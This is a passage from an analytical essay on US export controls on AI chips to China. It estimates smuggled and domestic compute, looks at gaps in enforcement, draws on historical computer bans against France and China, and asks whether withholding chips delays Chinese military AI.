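McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge from their documents how extensively the PLA uses American chips. Many requests also require domestic technology. In April 2026 the university that bought the 474-node cluster published a tender for a portable server with a Chinese Phytium processor and a Chinese operating system, but one small general-purpose machine is little evidence of what the university uses for AI. A requirement for a domestic server also does not necessarily rule out American chips. WireScreen found that military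 buyers often sought Chinese-branded machines with Nvidia chips inside.

### Nvidia's reply

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that the Chinese military does not need his company's chips and would not trust them. After the WireScreen study appeared, an Nvidia spokesman told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". He said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". He also told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested.

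The comparison with 100,000 chips is irrelevant to most weapons work, since a laboratory studying heat signatures does not need to train a frontier model. Bresnick notes that many PLA requests are for fairly small sums and have short deadlines, as one would expect from units trying out AI on particular tasks.

The claim about domestic chips is harder to dismiss. If it is right, cutting off American chips would inconvenience the PLA but not stop it. The PLA still requests Nvidia products, which suggests that Chinese chips are not perfect substitutes, perhaps because engineers have written their programs for Nvidia's software. But this doesn't show that the PLA couldn't work without Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in the claim, since it has lobbied to sell more chips to China.

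### How many chips reach China anyway

China gets its compute from legal imports, smuggling, its own factories and machines rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
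| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The figures for individual Chinese manufacturers add up to about 2.4 million chips, so Nvidia is about right that there are "millions", but they are not "to spare", since civilian companies want them too. The chips' combined rated speed equals that of only about 900,000 H100s, and ChinaTalk doubts that all of them perform as advertised.

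*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a higher estimate of smuggling than ChinaTalk, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods, which gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on their way to lawful customers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by how much each might sell.

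This agreement provides limited reassurance because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took much of its seller model from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and ChinaTalk started from the same work. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The result also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10 to 80 per cent.

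China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. US officials think that more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Since one of Nvidia's newer chips can equal two or more H100s, that figure is closer to Epoch AI's range than it first appears.

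### How complete a ban would have to be

The 474-node cluster gives a sense of how small military demand is beside these totals. If each node held eight chips, a common arrangement, and each chip matched an H100, the cluster would contain 3,792 H100-equivalents. That is 0.13 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute and 0.57 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips. According to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026), a civilian research cluster in Zhengzhou has 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips, nearly sixteen times the number assumed for the 474-node cluster.

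Even 3,792 is probably too high, because the contract price works out at only about $116,000 a node. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, eight chips would cost about twice as much as a whole node. If the nodes held eight A100s each, the cluster would have the computing power of only about 1,200 H100s.

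One can work out how much smuggling the United States would have to stop before a military user ran short. If smugglers bring in D chips and the user needs N, enforcement has to stop a share of at least

1 − N / D

The next table uses Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 for D and the rough numbers of chips needed from the earlier discussion of military uses. The calculation assumes that the military gets first choice of the chips that arrive and has no other source.

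| Military use | Chips needed | Share of smuggling to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a simple weapon | 8 | 99.999% |
| Training a drone to recognise targets | 32 | 99.995% |
| Adapting and running a general model for a large headquarters | 500 | 99.92% |
| Training a frontier model | 25,000 | 96.2% |

No customs service stops 99.9 per cent of smuggling in goods small enough to fit in a crate. A ban might still limit frontier training and the most demanding weapons simulations. To prevent China from building a machine with as many processors as El Capitan, which would take 40,000, the United States would have to stop about 94 per cent of smuggling. Even a perfect import ban would leave China with its own chips, equivalent to about 900,000 H100s.

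Assuming that the military gets first choice of chips probably makes the controls look weaker than they are. A PLA unit has to find a seller who will deal with it, and the failed tenders suggest that it sometimes cannot. Even a ban with many gaps can therefore delay the PLA and raise its costs, though it may not stop a determined laboratory from getting sixteen chips.

### Why enforcement misses the small buyer

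David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on". At the same hearing, a congresswoman said that BIS had only 11 officers checking on buyers overseas, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. The agency's total funding was about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year. In one criminal case, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers.

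The government has also been slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. It inspected the company in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to it. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell was still criticising the department in November 2026 for delaying restrictions on Megaspeed.

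Washington also left exporters unsure of the rules for a year. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from the end of the Biden administration. Guidance from BIS (2026) explained that companies still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned firms outside China, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. It also let existing data centres keep running. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) describes the guidance as an admission that American companies may have sold an untold number of chips to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime. FDD, a Washington think tank, wants stricter controls, but its criticism of the confusion seems fair.

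More officers and clearer rules would probably help most against the largest sellers. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. No court has confirmed the allegations in either case. If they are true, the United States could have deprived Chinese AI companies of a great deal of compute by stopping both schemes at the start. The remaining cases would still amount to about 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly eight clusters of 3,792.

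The universities and institutes in the C4ADS study, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, bought their 56 chips over about six months. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. But a crackdown on billion-dollar schemes could leave small purchases like these largely unaffected.

Renting creates a similar problem. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had awarded a 20-million-yuan contract (about $2.8 million) for time on chips in a Chinese commercial data centre. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would rent 160 chips for a year. No shipment crosses a border when the military sends its work to such a centre, so customs officers have nothing to stop. The BIS rule of November 2026 addresses data centres that give Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 750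 H100s. That threshold is sensible for catching companies that train large models, but it is several times what this contract would buy.

### The indirect route through civilian companies

McFaul and Bresnick's main argument for the controls is that China's best AI models come from civilian companies and the PLA adopts those models, so a ban that slows the companies will also slow the PLA. This argument does not depend on keeping every chip from the PLA. Civilian demand is large enough for a leaky ban to matter, because a company that wanted 100,000 chips and got 50,000 is worse off.

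McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems using civilian models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and analysis of flight paths. Others wanted to connect such models to software for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles, training for cyber attacks and producing propaganda. Many of these models also depended on foreign chips. The Wire China cites Epoch AI research that found developers trained over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware.

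It is less clear how much compute tighter controls would take from the companies. If the compute used at the frontier doubles every d months, a company that has C when it would otherwise have had C₀ falls behind by about

d × log₂(C₀ / C)

Smuggled chips and remote access make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total for China's compute. If the United States closed off both and China found no replacement, its compute would roughly halve. Assuming compute doubles every six months, Chinese companies would fall about six months further behind. This six-month figure is crude because it treats a country's total compute as one company's training budget. It also covers only what stricter enforcement might add, not the effect of existing controls. That effect may be larger, since Epoch AI's import data suggest that only about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, against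 72 per cent in the United States.

According to ChinaTalk, connection delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using remote chips for large-scale training. That seems doubtful, because Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models in overseas data centres, and Bresnick also says they do this. If so, the November rule could matter more for Chinese military AI in the long run than another crackdown on small shipments, even if no PLA unit has ever rented those machines.

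The argument is weakest at its last step, that a better model leads to a better weapon. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s planned to use models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, at a time when DeepSeek's largest model had 671 billion. A six-month delay in frontier models would hardly matter for work like that. Cyber attacks and the command of drone swarms probably benefit more from the best available model. But McFaul and Bresnick do not measure how much a better model improves any of these tasks, and a request for a DeepSeek system is not evidence that the system works.

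Chip controls probably slow some Chinese military AI by slowing the civilian companies behind it. They are much less likely to delay a nuclear weapons laboratory or missile designer that needs a modest number of chips now.

### Chips inside Russian and Iranian weapons

Drones and missiles carry small embedded chips, most of which fall below the performance thresholds in the export rules for China. But since February 2022 the United States and its allies have restricted exports of nearly all semiconductors to Russia, including very simple ones. Iran has been under a broad American embargo for decades, and in February 2023 BIS extended its controls to many foreign-made parts for Iranian drones. If denying a state ordinary chips could stop it from making guided weapons, the effect should be visible in Russia and Iran.

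In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 Russian military systems, many captured or recovered in Ukraine. It identified at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most from American companies. Later that year Conflict Armament Research, which traces the origins of weapons, examined Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and found that American companies had made 82 per cent of the components it documented. These findings do not show that the companies sold anything to Russia or Iran, because distributors worldwide resell such parts, and cars and household appliances use many of the same ones.

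Many of the parts found in 2022 could have come from stocks that Russia and Iran had bought earlier. A North Korean ballistic missile that Russia fired at Kharkiv in January 2024 is better evidence of continuing supply. Conflict Armament Research found more than 290 foreign components in it, about three quarters of them linked to American companies. Production dates on the parts indicated that North Korea assembled the missile no earlier than March 2023, when it had been under UN sanctions for more than 16 years.

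The controls have raised prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent on sales to Russia between 2021 and 2024, but by only 9 per cent on sales of similar goods elsewhere. The effect on quantity looks smaller. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of the goods most important to its weapons makers were worth only about 10 per cent less in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Since prices had risen, the number of parts must have fallen by more than 10 per cent.

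A much higher price for electronics need not make a weapon much more expensive. If electronics make up 20 per cent of a drone's cost, an invented figure, an 87 per cent rise in their price adds about 17 per cent to the total. A government at war would usually pay the extra 17 per cent.

Russian weapons output rose despite the controls. RUSI estimated that Russia made 420 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2023, up from 56 in 2021. The Ukrainian air force counted more than 6,000 long-range drones launched by Russia in July 2025 alone, many of them Russian-made versions of the Iranian Shahed and some decoys. The controls may still have had an effect, since Russia also put far more money and labour into weapons and might have made even more without the controls. But the figures show that this extra effort outweighed whatever capacity Russia lost, as the security account predicts for a state at war.

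The evidence about quality is weaker. In 2022 US officials said Russian equipment contained chips taken from dishwashers and refrigerators, which suggested that shortages would soon make Russian weapons worse. Some substitutes may well have been less reliable, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish failures caused by poor chips from those caused by hurried assembly or Ukrainian jamming. Meanwhile, Russia has improved its Shahed-type drones, for example by fitting antennas that resist jamming.

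In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that it had found a module from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family in a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which could search for and choose targets on its own. The cheapest of these modules cost a few hundred dollars. Exporting them to Russia was already illegal, so the find shows that the ban did not keep them all out, though a handful of wrecks is too few to tell how many Russia has. Russia needs a new module for every drone it loses, so a steady supply matters more to it than to a laboratory that buys sixteen chips and keeps them for years.

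## Whether withholding chips delays a state or builds its own industry

Slowing China's civilian AI companies slows the PLA only while those companies cannot get equally good chips at home. How long that lasts depends on how quickly China can replace denied imports with its own products, a process called domestic substitution. If a substitute takes three years to arrive, a ban can delay work that needs the chip by up to three years, but a second ban on the same chip will achieve little. The United States refused computers to nuclear weapons laboratories in France in the 1960s and in China in 2015, and both cases are old enough to show what the laboratories used instead.

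### The machines France could not buy

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and wanted a hydrogen bomb next. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* told US agencies to refuse help that was likely to assist the French nuclear force by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". A refusal could therefore be worthwhile even if it only delayed the French force, reduced its quality or raised its cost.

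Two proposed computer sales to France soon tested the policy. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Rusk wrote that the question was mainly whether blocking the sales would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade. He had already decided that refusing France 63 kilograms of uranium-235 would cause it "only minor technical inconvenience". He was less sure about the computers and put off a recommendation.

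According to the historian Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), France's Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both civil and military nuclear work, became interested in the large computers that the American firms Control Data and IBM announced in 1964. The US government refused an export licence in May 1965. Control Data's 6600 was then the fastest computer in the world, about three times as fast as the IBM Stretch that France's weapons laboratory at Limeil already had.

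The two governments compromised in October 1966. The commission's civil side could buy large American computers, but the ban remained for the weapons division. The civil side got a 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The arrangement relied on the commission to keep its bomb designers off these machines.

France tested a hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic bomb. The same step had taken the United States a little over seven years, Britain and the Soviet Union between four and five, and China less than three. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, Billaud and Journé (2008) mostly blame the French government for the delay, rather than the computer ban. Pierre Billaud, who directed the Limeil laboratory from 1962 to 1966, recalls that the defence ministry refused to pay for research on hydrogen bombs because it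 wanted simpler warheads first and worried about the cost to conventional forces. In 1962 a minister had mentioned 1970 as a possible test date, two years later than the test took place.

Computing time was scarce at Limeil. In June 1965, a month after the American refusal, the head of the fusion group demanded all of the laboratory's computers for a new program, which he thought was the only sure solution. Billaud believed that the team needed an idea rather than a better program, and removed him. Since Billaud won that argument, he has a reason to play down the shortage. By his own account, though, simulations on the Stretch helped the team see what a design had to achieve, so a faster machine might have saved some months. But China had built its hydrogen bomb with much slower computers than France had, so it is hard to believe that the ban delayed France by years.

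The French government also tried to build a computer industry. It launched Plan Calcul in 1966, partly in response to the American refusal, and created a national computer company, CII. Mounier-Kuhn's account suggests that CII would not have replaced the 6600 soon, because the programme aimed at medium-sized business machines and its plans for a large computer were very vague. *Plan Calcul* (2022) finds that the government wanted a commercial industry but ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. France kept buying American computers, and by 1969 it had 148 large machines of all makes, more than any other country in Europe.

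The ban on computer sales to the French weapons division outlasted the policy behind it. From 1970 President Nixon secretly helped France with its ballistic missiles, and the French said this saved them "time and money", according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. Yet in 1974 the US government advised IBM not to pursue a computer sale to the French weapons programme. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote in 1975 that officials were holding up a licence for a newer Control Data machine, the 7600, because the 1964 memorandum and the 1966 compromise still required it.

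*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended approving the computer sale to France in 1976. Kissinger thought that a refusal would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". France might get by without the new computer by combining several less advanced American ones it already had. Chinese companies use a similar workaround today by wiring weaker chips together.

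### Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and the department refused. In February 2015 the department put the National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) said the university had used American parts to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, which the US government believed were helping with work on nuclear explosives.

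Tianhe-2 was then the fastest computer in the world. Its owners had planned to upgrade it in 2015 to more than 110 petaflops (110,000 trillion calculations a second). MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban* reported that the upgrade depended largely on new Intel chips.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, with a measured speed of 93 petaflops, nearly three times that of Tianhe-2. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016), it had 40,960 processors, all designed and built in China.

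The ban is unlikely to have created the Chinese chip in TaihuLight, even though the machine appeared only 16 months after the Entity List decision. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) traces the ShenWei processors to 2006 and describes the one in TaihuLight as the fourth generation. The third generation had powered a smaller machine in 2011, according to TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93 petaflop machine*. A new processor usually takes several years to design, so work on the fourth generation had almost certainly begun before the US government refused Intel a licence.

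The ban probably had more influence on China's later supercomputers. Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500 list, summed up China's new attitude in his 2016 slides as "Anything but from the US". By then China was developing three lines of supercomputers, and its plans for the next generation ruled out American chips.

The Tianhe-2 upgrade is a better measure of the delay. The defence university replaced Intel's accelerator chips with its own, the Matrix-2000, but kept the Intel main processors installed before the ban. The upgraded machine entered the TOP500 list in June 2018 with a peak speed of about 100 petaflops, about three years late and slightly slower than planned. In a blog post, Rupp, a specialist in scientific computing, gave a personal estimate of "a year or two" for the delay to China's supercomputing plans. That shorter delay is reasonable for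 China as a whole, because TaihuLight exceeded the planned upgrade's peak speed only a year after the upgrade was due.

TaihuLight was poorly suited to some physics simulations, however. On HPCG, a benchmark that tests how well a computer moves data through its memory, it reached 0.37 petaflops in 2016, while the older Tianhe-2 reached 0.58. Many scientific simulations depend heavily on moving data, so a weapons laboratory running them might have preferred Tianhe-2.

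There is no visible delay to any Chinese weapon. China had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs by 1967, and Tianhe-2 kept running after the ban. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in 2025. That growth depended much more on plutonium, missiles and a decision to expand than on Intel's latest chip. The missing processors may have slowed work on new warhead designs, but outsiders could not see such a delay.

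In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added seven more Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the centre that housed TaihuLight and the Shanghai centre that had designed its chip. The US government had moved from withholding processors to hindering the people who made replacements for them. The October 2022 controls extended this approach to China's whole advanced chip industry.

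### How many AI chips China can make

China's total output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022, the first decline in several years, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Most of those chips were not for AI, and demand for electronics was weak that year, so the controls probably explain little of the fall. They have had a clearer effect on how advanced China's chips are, largely keeping its factories from going beyond the seven-nanometre generation. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, a factory has to expose the same layer of silicon several times to print such fine patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and makes a defect more likely.

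Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely because they cover different things. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's maximum.

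Part of the difference may come from old stock. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, which Huawei obtained through shell companies before TSMC cut off the supply in 2024. Each 910C chip contains two of these pieces, so the stock could have supplied up to a million chips before losses. ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips, equal to about 900,000 H100s, may therefore include many that contain Taiwanese silicon. Those chips would be evidence of Huawei's success in evading the controls more than of Chinese factories' ability to replace imports.

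In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's output that year equalled about 5 per cent of Nvidia's, measured by total computing power rather than number of chips. He forecast that this share would fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese output can therefore grow quickly while China falls further behind. McGuire supports the controls, and his forecasts rely partly on Huawei's published plans, which Huawei could exceed.

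The next table compares individual chips. TPP is the measure of processing performance in the US export rules, and memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. The figures come from the manufacturers' specifications, and Huawei's are harder to verify.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, designed for China | 2,400 | 4.0 |
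| Huawei Ascend 950PR, planned for early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8.0 |

On paper, the 910C has about four fifths of the H200's processing performance. Huawei's next chip was to have less processing performance than the 910C, which suggests that Huawei was designing for what Chinese factories could make in quantity. That chip's low memory bandwidth suggests that memory was the other main bottleneck.

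An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had built up large stocks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. A 910C uses eight stacks, so two million would be enough for 250,000 chips. If Huawei had processors for 600,000 but no other memory, it could finish only

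min(600,000, 2,000,000 / 8) = 250,000

Spending more on processor production would not raise that number until CXMT produced more memory or Huawei found another source. Huawei has since announced its own memory for the Ascend 950 series.

China has done better at making much of the equipment its chip factories use. CSIS reports that Chinese companies supplied about 10 to 15 per cent of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Their share of the equipment for etching and for depositing thin films has reached 40 per cent. Much of this equipment probably goes to factories making older kinds of chips.

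China is far behind in lithography. A team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers has reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine, using parts from older ASML equipment. When Reuters reported this in December 2025, the machine had not produced a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even success in 2028 would come six years after the first American controls in 2022, and factories would then need time to use the machines reliably. But China was trying to get such a machine before 2022, and the Dutch government had stopped ASML from shipping one since 2019, so the American controls cannot explain the whole delay.

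### What the compute gap is worth in months

According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If frontier training compute doubles every six months, a company with a seventh of its rival's compute is about 17 months behind.

Chinese models have been closer than that. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese developers therefore seem to have made up for more than half of their disadvantage in compute, perhaps through better engineering, by learning from American models, or by devoting more of their chips to training. Test scores may also make the models look closer than they are in use, because a company short of chips can train a good model but struggle to serve many customers.

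American controls did not cause the whole gap. American companies would have spent more on AI in any case, since they have larger cloud businesses and more investors. Nvidia has said that China used to account for 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China would otherwise have kept that share of the world's AI compute, instead of about 10 per cent, the controls cut its supply by a factor of between 2 and 2.5. The same formula then gives a delay of

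6 × log₂(2) = 6 months, to 6 × log₂(2.5) = 8 months

This is a rough guess at how far the controls have set back China's leading AI companies. The true figure is lower if those companies would have bought fewer chips anyway, and higher if they would have joined the spending boom in the United States. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not money, so access to chips seems to have been the limit for DeepSeek at least.

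### Selling the H200 to a reluctant buyer

The US government has not consistently tried to keep compute from China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent. The January 2026 licensing rule put this into practice. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the government's share as a 25 per cent tariff. The government can collect it because the chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China.

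China then restricted the purchases itself. CSIS reports that the government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning a cap on how many advanced AI chips they could import. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents not to bring in the H200. Later that month Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s for its largest internet companies. But on 25 February Nvidia said it had earned nothing from these sales, although the US government had licensed small amounts, and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

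If 400,000 chips had arrived, they would have added about 14 per cent to ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's compute. With a six-month doubling time, that equals roughly one month of growth at the frontier. Several batches would matter more, especially to companies that could put all the chips in one cluster.

The effect of the controls is harder to judge when China turns down chips that Washington is willing to sell, because the resulting shortage is partly China's own choice. China's leaders appear willing to accept slower progress now to depend less on the United States later. CSIS quotes a view that "escaping this chokehold is more important in the long run" than temporary advances. A state with these priorities may be easier to delay than its security interests alone would suggest, because its extra effort goes first into factories that will take years to yield results.

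Members of Congress from both parties have tried to limit the president's freedom to approve chip sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to chips rented over a network. That month its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip exports much as it can block arms sales.

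The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain where their licences allow. Chatham House noted in April 2026 that the bill was still moving through Congress and that a committee there had just advanced a range of other export control bills. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. BIS has dealt with part of the rental problem through its November rule, but a later administration could withdraw that rule more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

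### Did the controls create the substitutes?

CSIS argues that the controls have mainly sped up China's drive for self-reliance. For decades, Chinese officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies resisted because foreign ones were better. The controls gave them a reason to switch, because they could now lose their supply of American chips. Chinese chipmakers gained customers whose orders paid for improvements and whose complaints showed them what to fix. On this view, the controls helped Chinese industry in a way that an estimated $150 billion of public money since 2014 had not.

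Defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to build its own chip industry. It began its largest chip programme in 2014 and aimed to meet 70 per cent of its demand from domestic production by the end of 2025, but reached about 30 per cent. The ShenWei processors predate that programme. If Beijing would have pursued its own chips anyway, selling it American ones would have given Chinese AI companies more compute without ending the effort to replace American chips.

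The size of a state's investment funds indicates how hard it is trying to build a chip industry, whether or not it succeeds. China's main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The third round was about as large as the first two combined, which fits the claim that the 2022 controls made China try harder. But the second round was already nearly 50% larger than the first, so at least some of the later increase would probably have happened without those controls. The United States had also restricted ZTE and Huawei between 2018 and 2020, so the growth before 2022 took place partly under American pressure.

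Domestic chipmakers' market share is limited evidence that they are replacing foreign suppliers, because it also rises when imports fall. CSIS cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. If a country buys 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, and a ban then stops 60 of the foreign ones, the domestic share rises from 20 to 50 per cent even though local factories make no more chips and the country gets 60 per cent fewer in total. Output and quality are better measures of substitution. According to CSIS, Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, and at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. But Alibaba claims only that the Zhenwu is comparable to the H20, one of the weakest AI chips that Nvidia sold to data centres.

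CSIS has good evidence that the controls made Chinese companies more willing to buy Chinese products, but less evidence that the controls have already led to chips China would not otherwise have had. It also accepts that in the short run the controls have slowed China's work on large AI models, military simulations and supercomputing, though it gives no example of a delayed military project.

Chatham House argues instead that chips matter less than they used to, because developers can get more from the same hardware through better algorithms, and companies gain as much from putting AI to use quickly as from having the best model. DeepSeek released strong, cheap models despite its limited supply of chips. This shows that controls on hardware alone will not stop Chinese AI, which is all Chatham House claims, but it is much weaker evidence that the controls cause no delay. American companies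 can also adopt published improvements and apply them to more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

It recommends adding other controls, such as checks on who rents chips and limits on what the most powerful models will do for a user. These might close some gaps, but they would not solve the problem that CSIS describes. American equipment makers told CSIS that their sales to China were growing much more slowly because Chinese factories were designing out their tools. Once those factories no longer need American tools, Washington cannot gain leverage in a crisis by threatening to withhold them. A control that delays China by several months now may therefore make later controls less effective.

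### How much harder China would have to work

ChinaTalk's estimates allow a rough test of how much extra effort could cancel a complete ban. On the central figures, Chinese-made chips supply about 32 per cent of China's compute. If the United States closed off all the foreign sources, China would lose the other 68 per cent. The break-even formula gives the extra effort needed as

c / (1 − c) = 0.68 / 0.32 ≈ 2.1

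China would thus need to add 2.1 times its present domestic compute, bringing the total to a little over three times the present amount. This would take about 20 months if its stock of home-made chips doubled every year, a rate assumed here for illustration. The 2.1 figure is very uncertain. It falls to 1.1 if all of ChinaTalk's ranges are taken at the end most favourable to China, and rises to 6.6 at the least favourable end.

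If high-bandwidth memory is the limit, as the estimate for CXMT suggests, the formula does not apply, and the delay would last until the country obtained enough memory. Either way, the 20 months would be a delay to the country's AI industry as a whole, measured against the compute it has now.

The result matters much less for a weapons laboratory. The 40,000 chips needed to match El Capitan's processor count are less than 5 per cent of what China would still have after losing every foreign source. Those chips might be less suitable for physics than American ones, as TaihuLight's were for some simulations, but there would be enough of them. A government that runs short can also take chips from civilian companies, so its weapons designers would probably be the last to lose access.

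## Whether AI know-how can be withheld

A weapons laboratory that has enough chips still has to know how to use them. The know-how behind military AI takes four forms: published methods, the weights of trained models (the numbers a model learns in training), the answers a model gives its users, and the skill of the people who do the work. A government needs a different tool to withhold each one.

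### What bomb designers cannot write down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that documents alone are not enough to design a nuclear weapon. They interviewed designers from the American weapons laboratories, who explained that their computer programs only approximate an explosion. A designer has to judge how far to trust a result, and learns this over years of working beside experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone with this skill retired without passing it on, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb.

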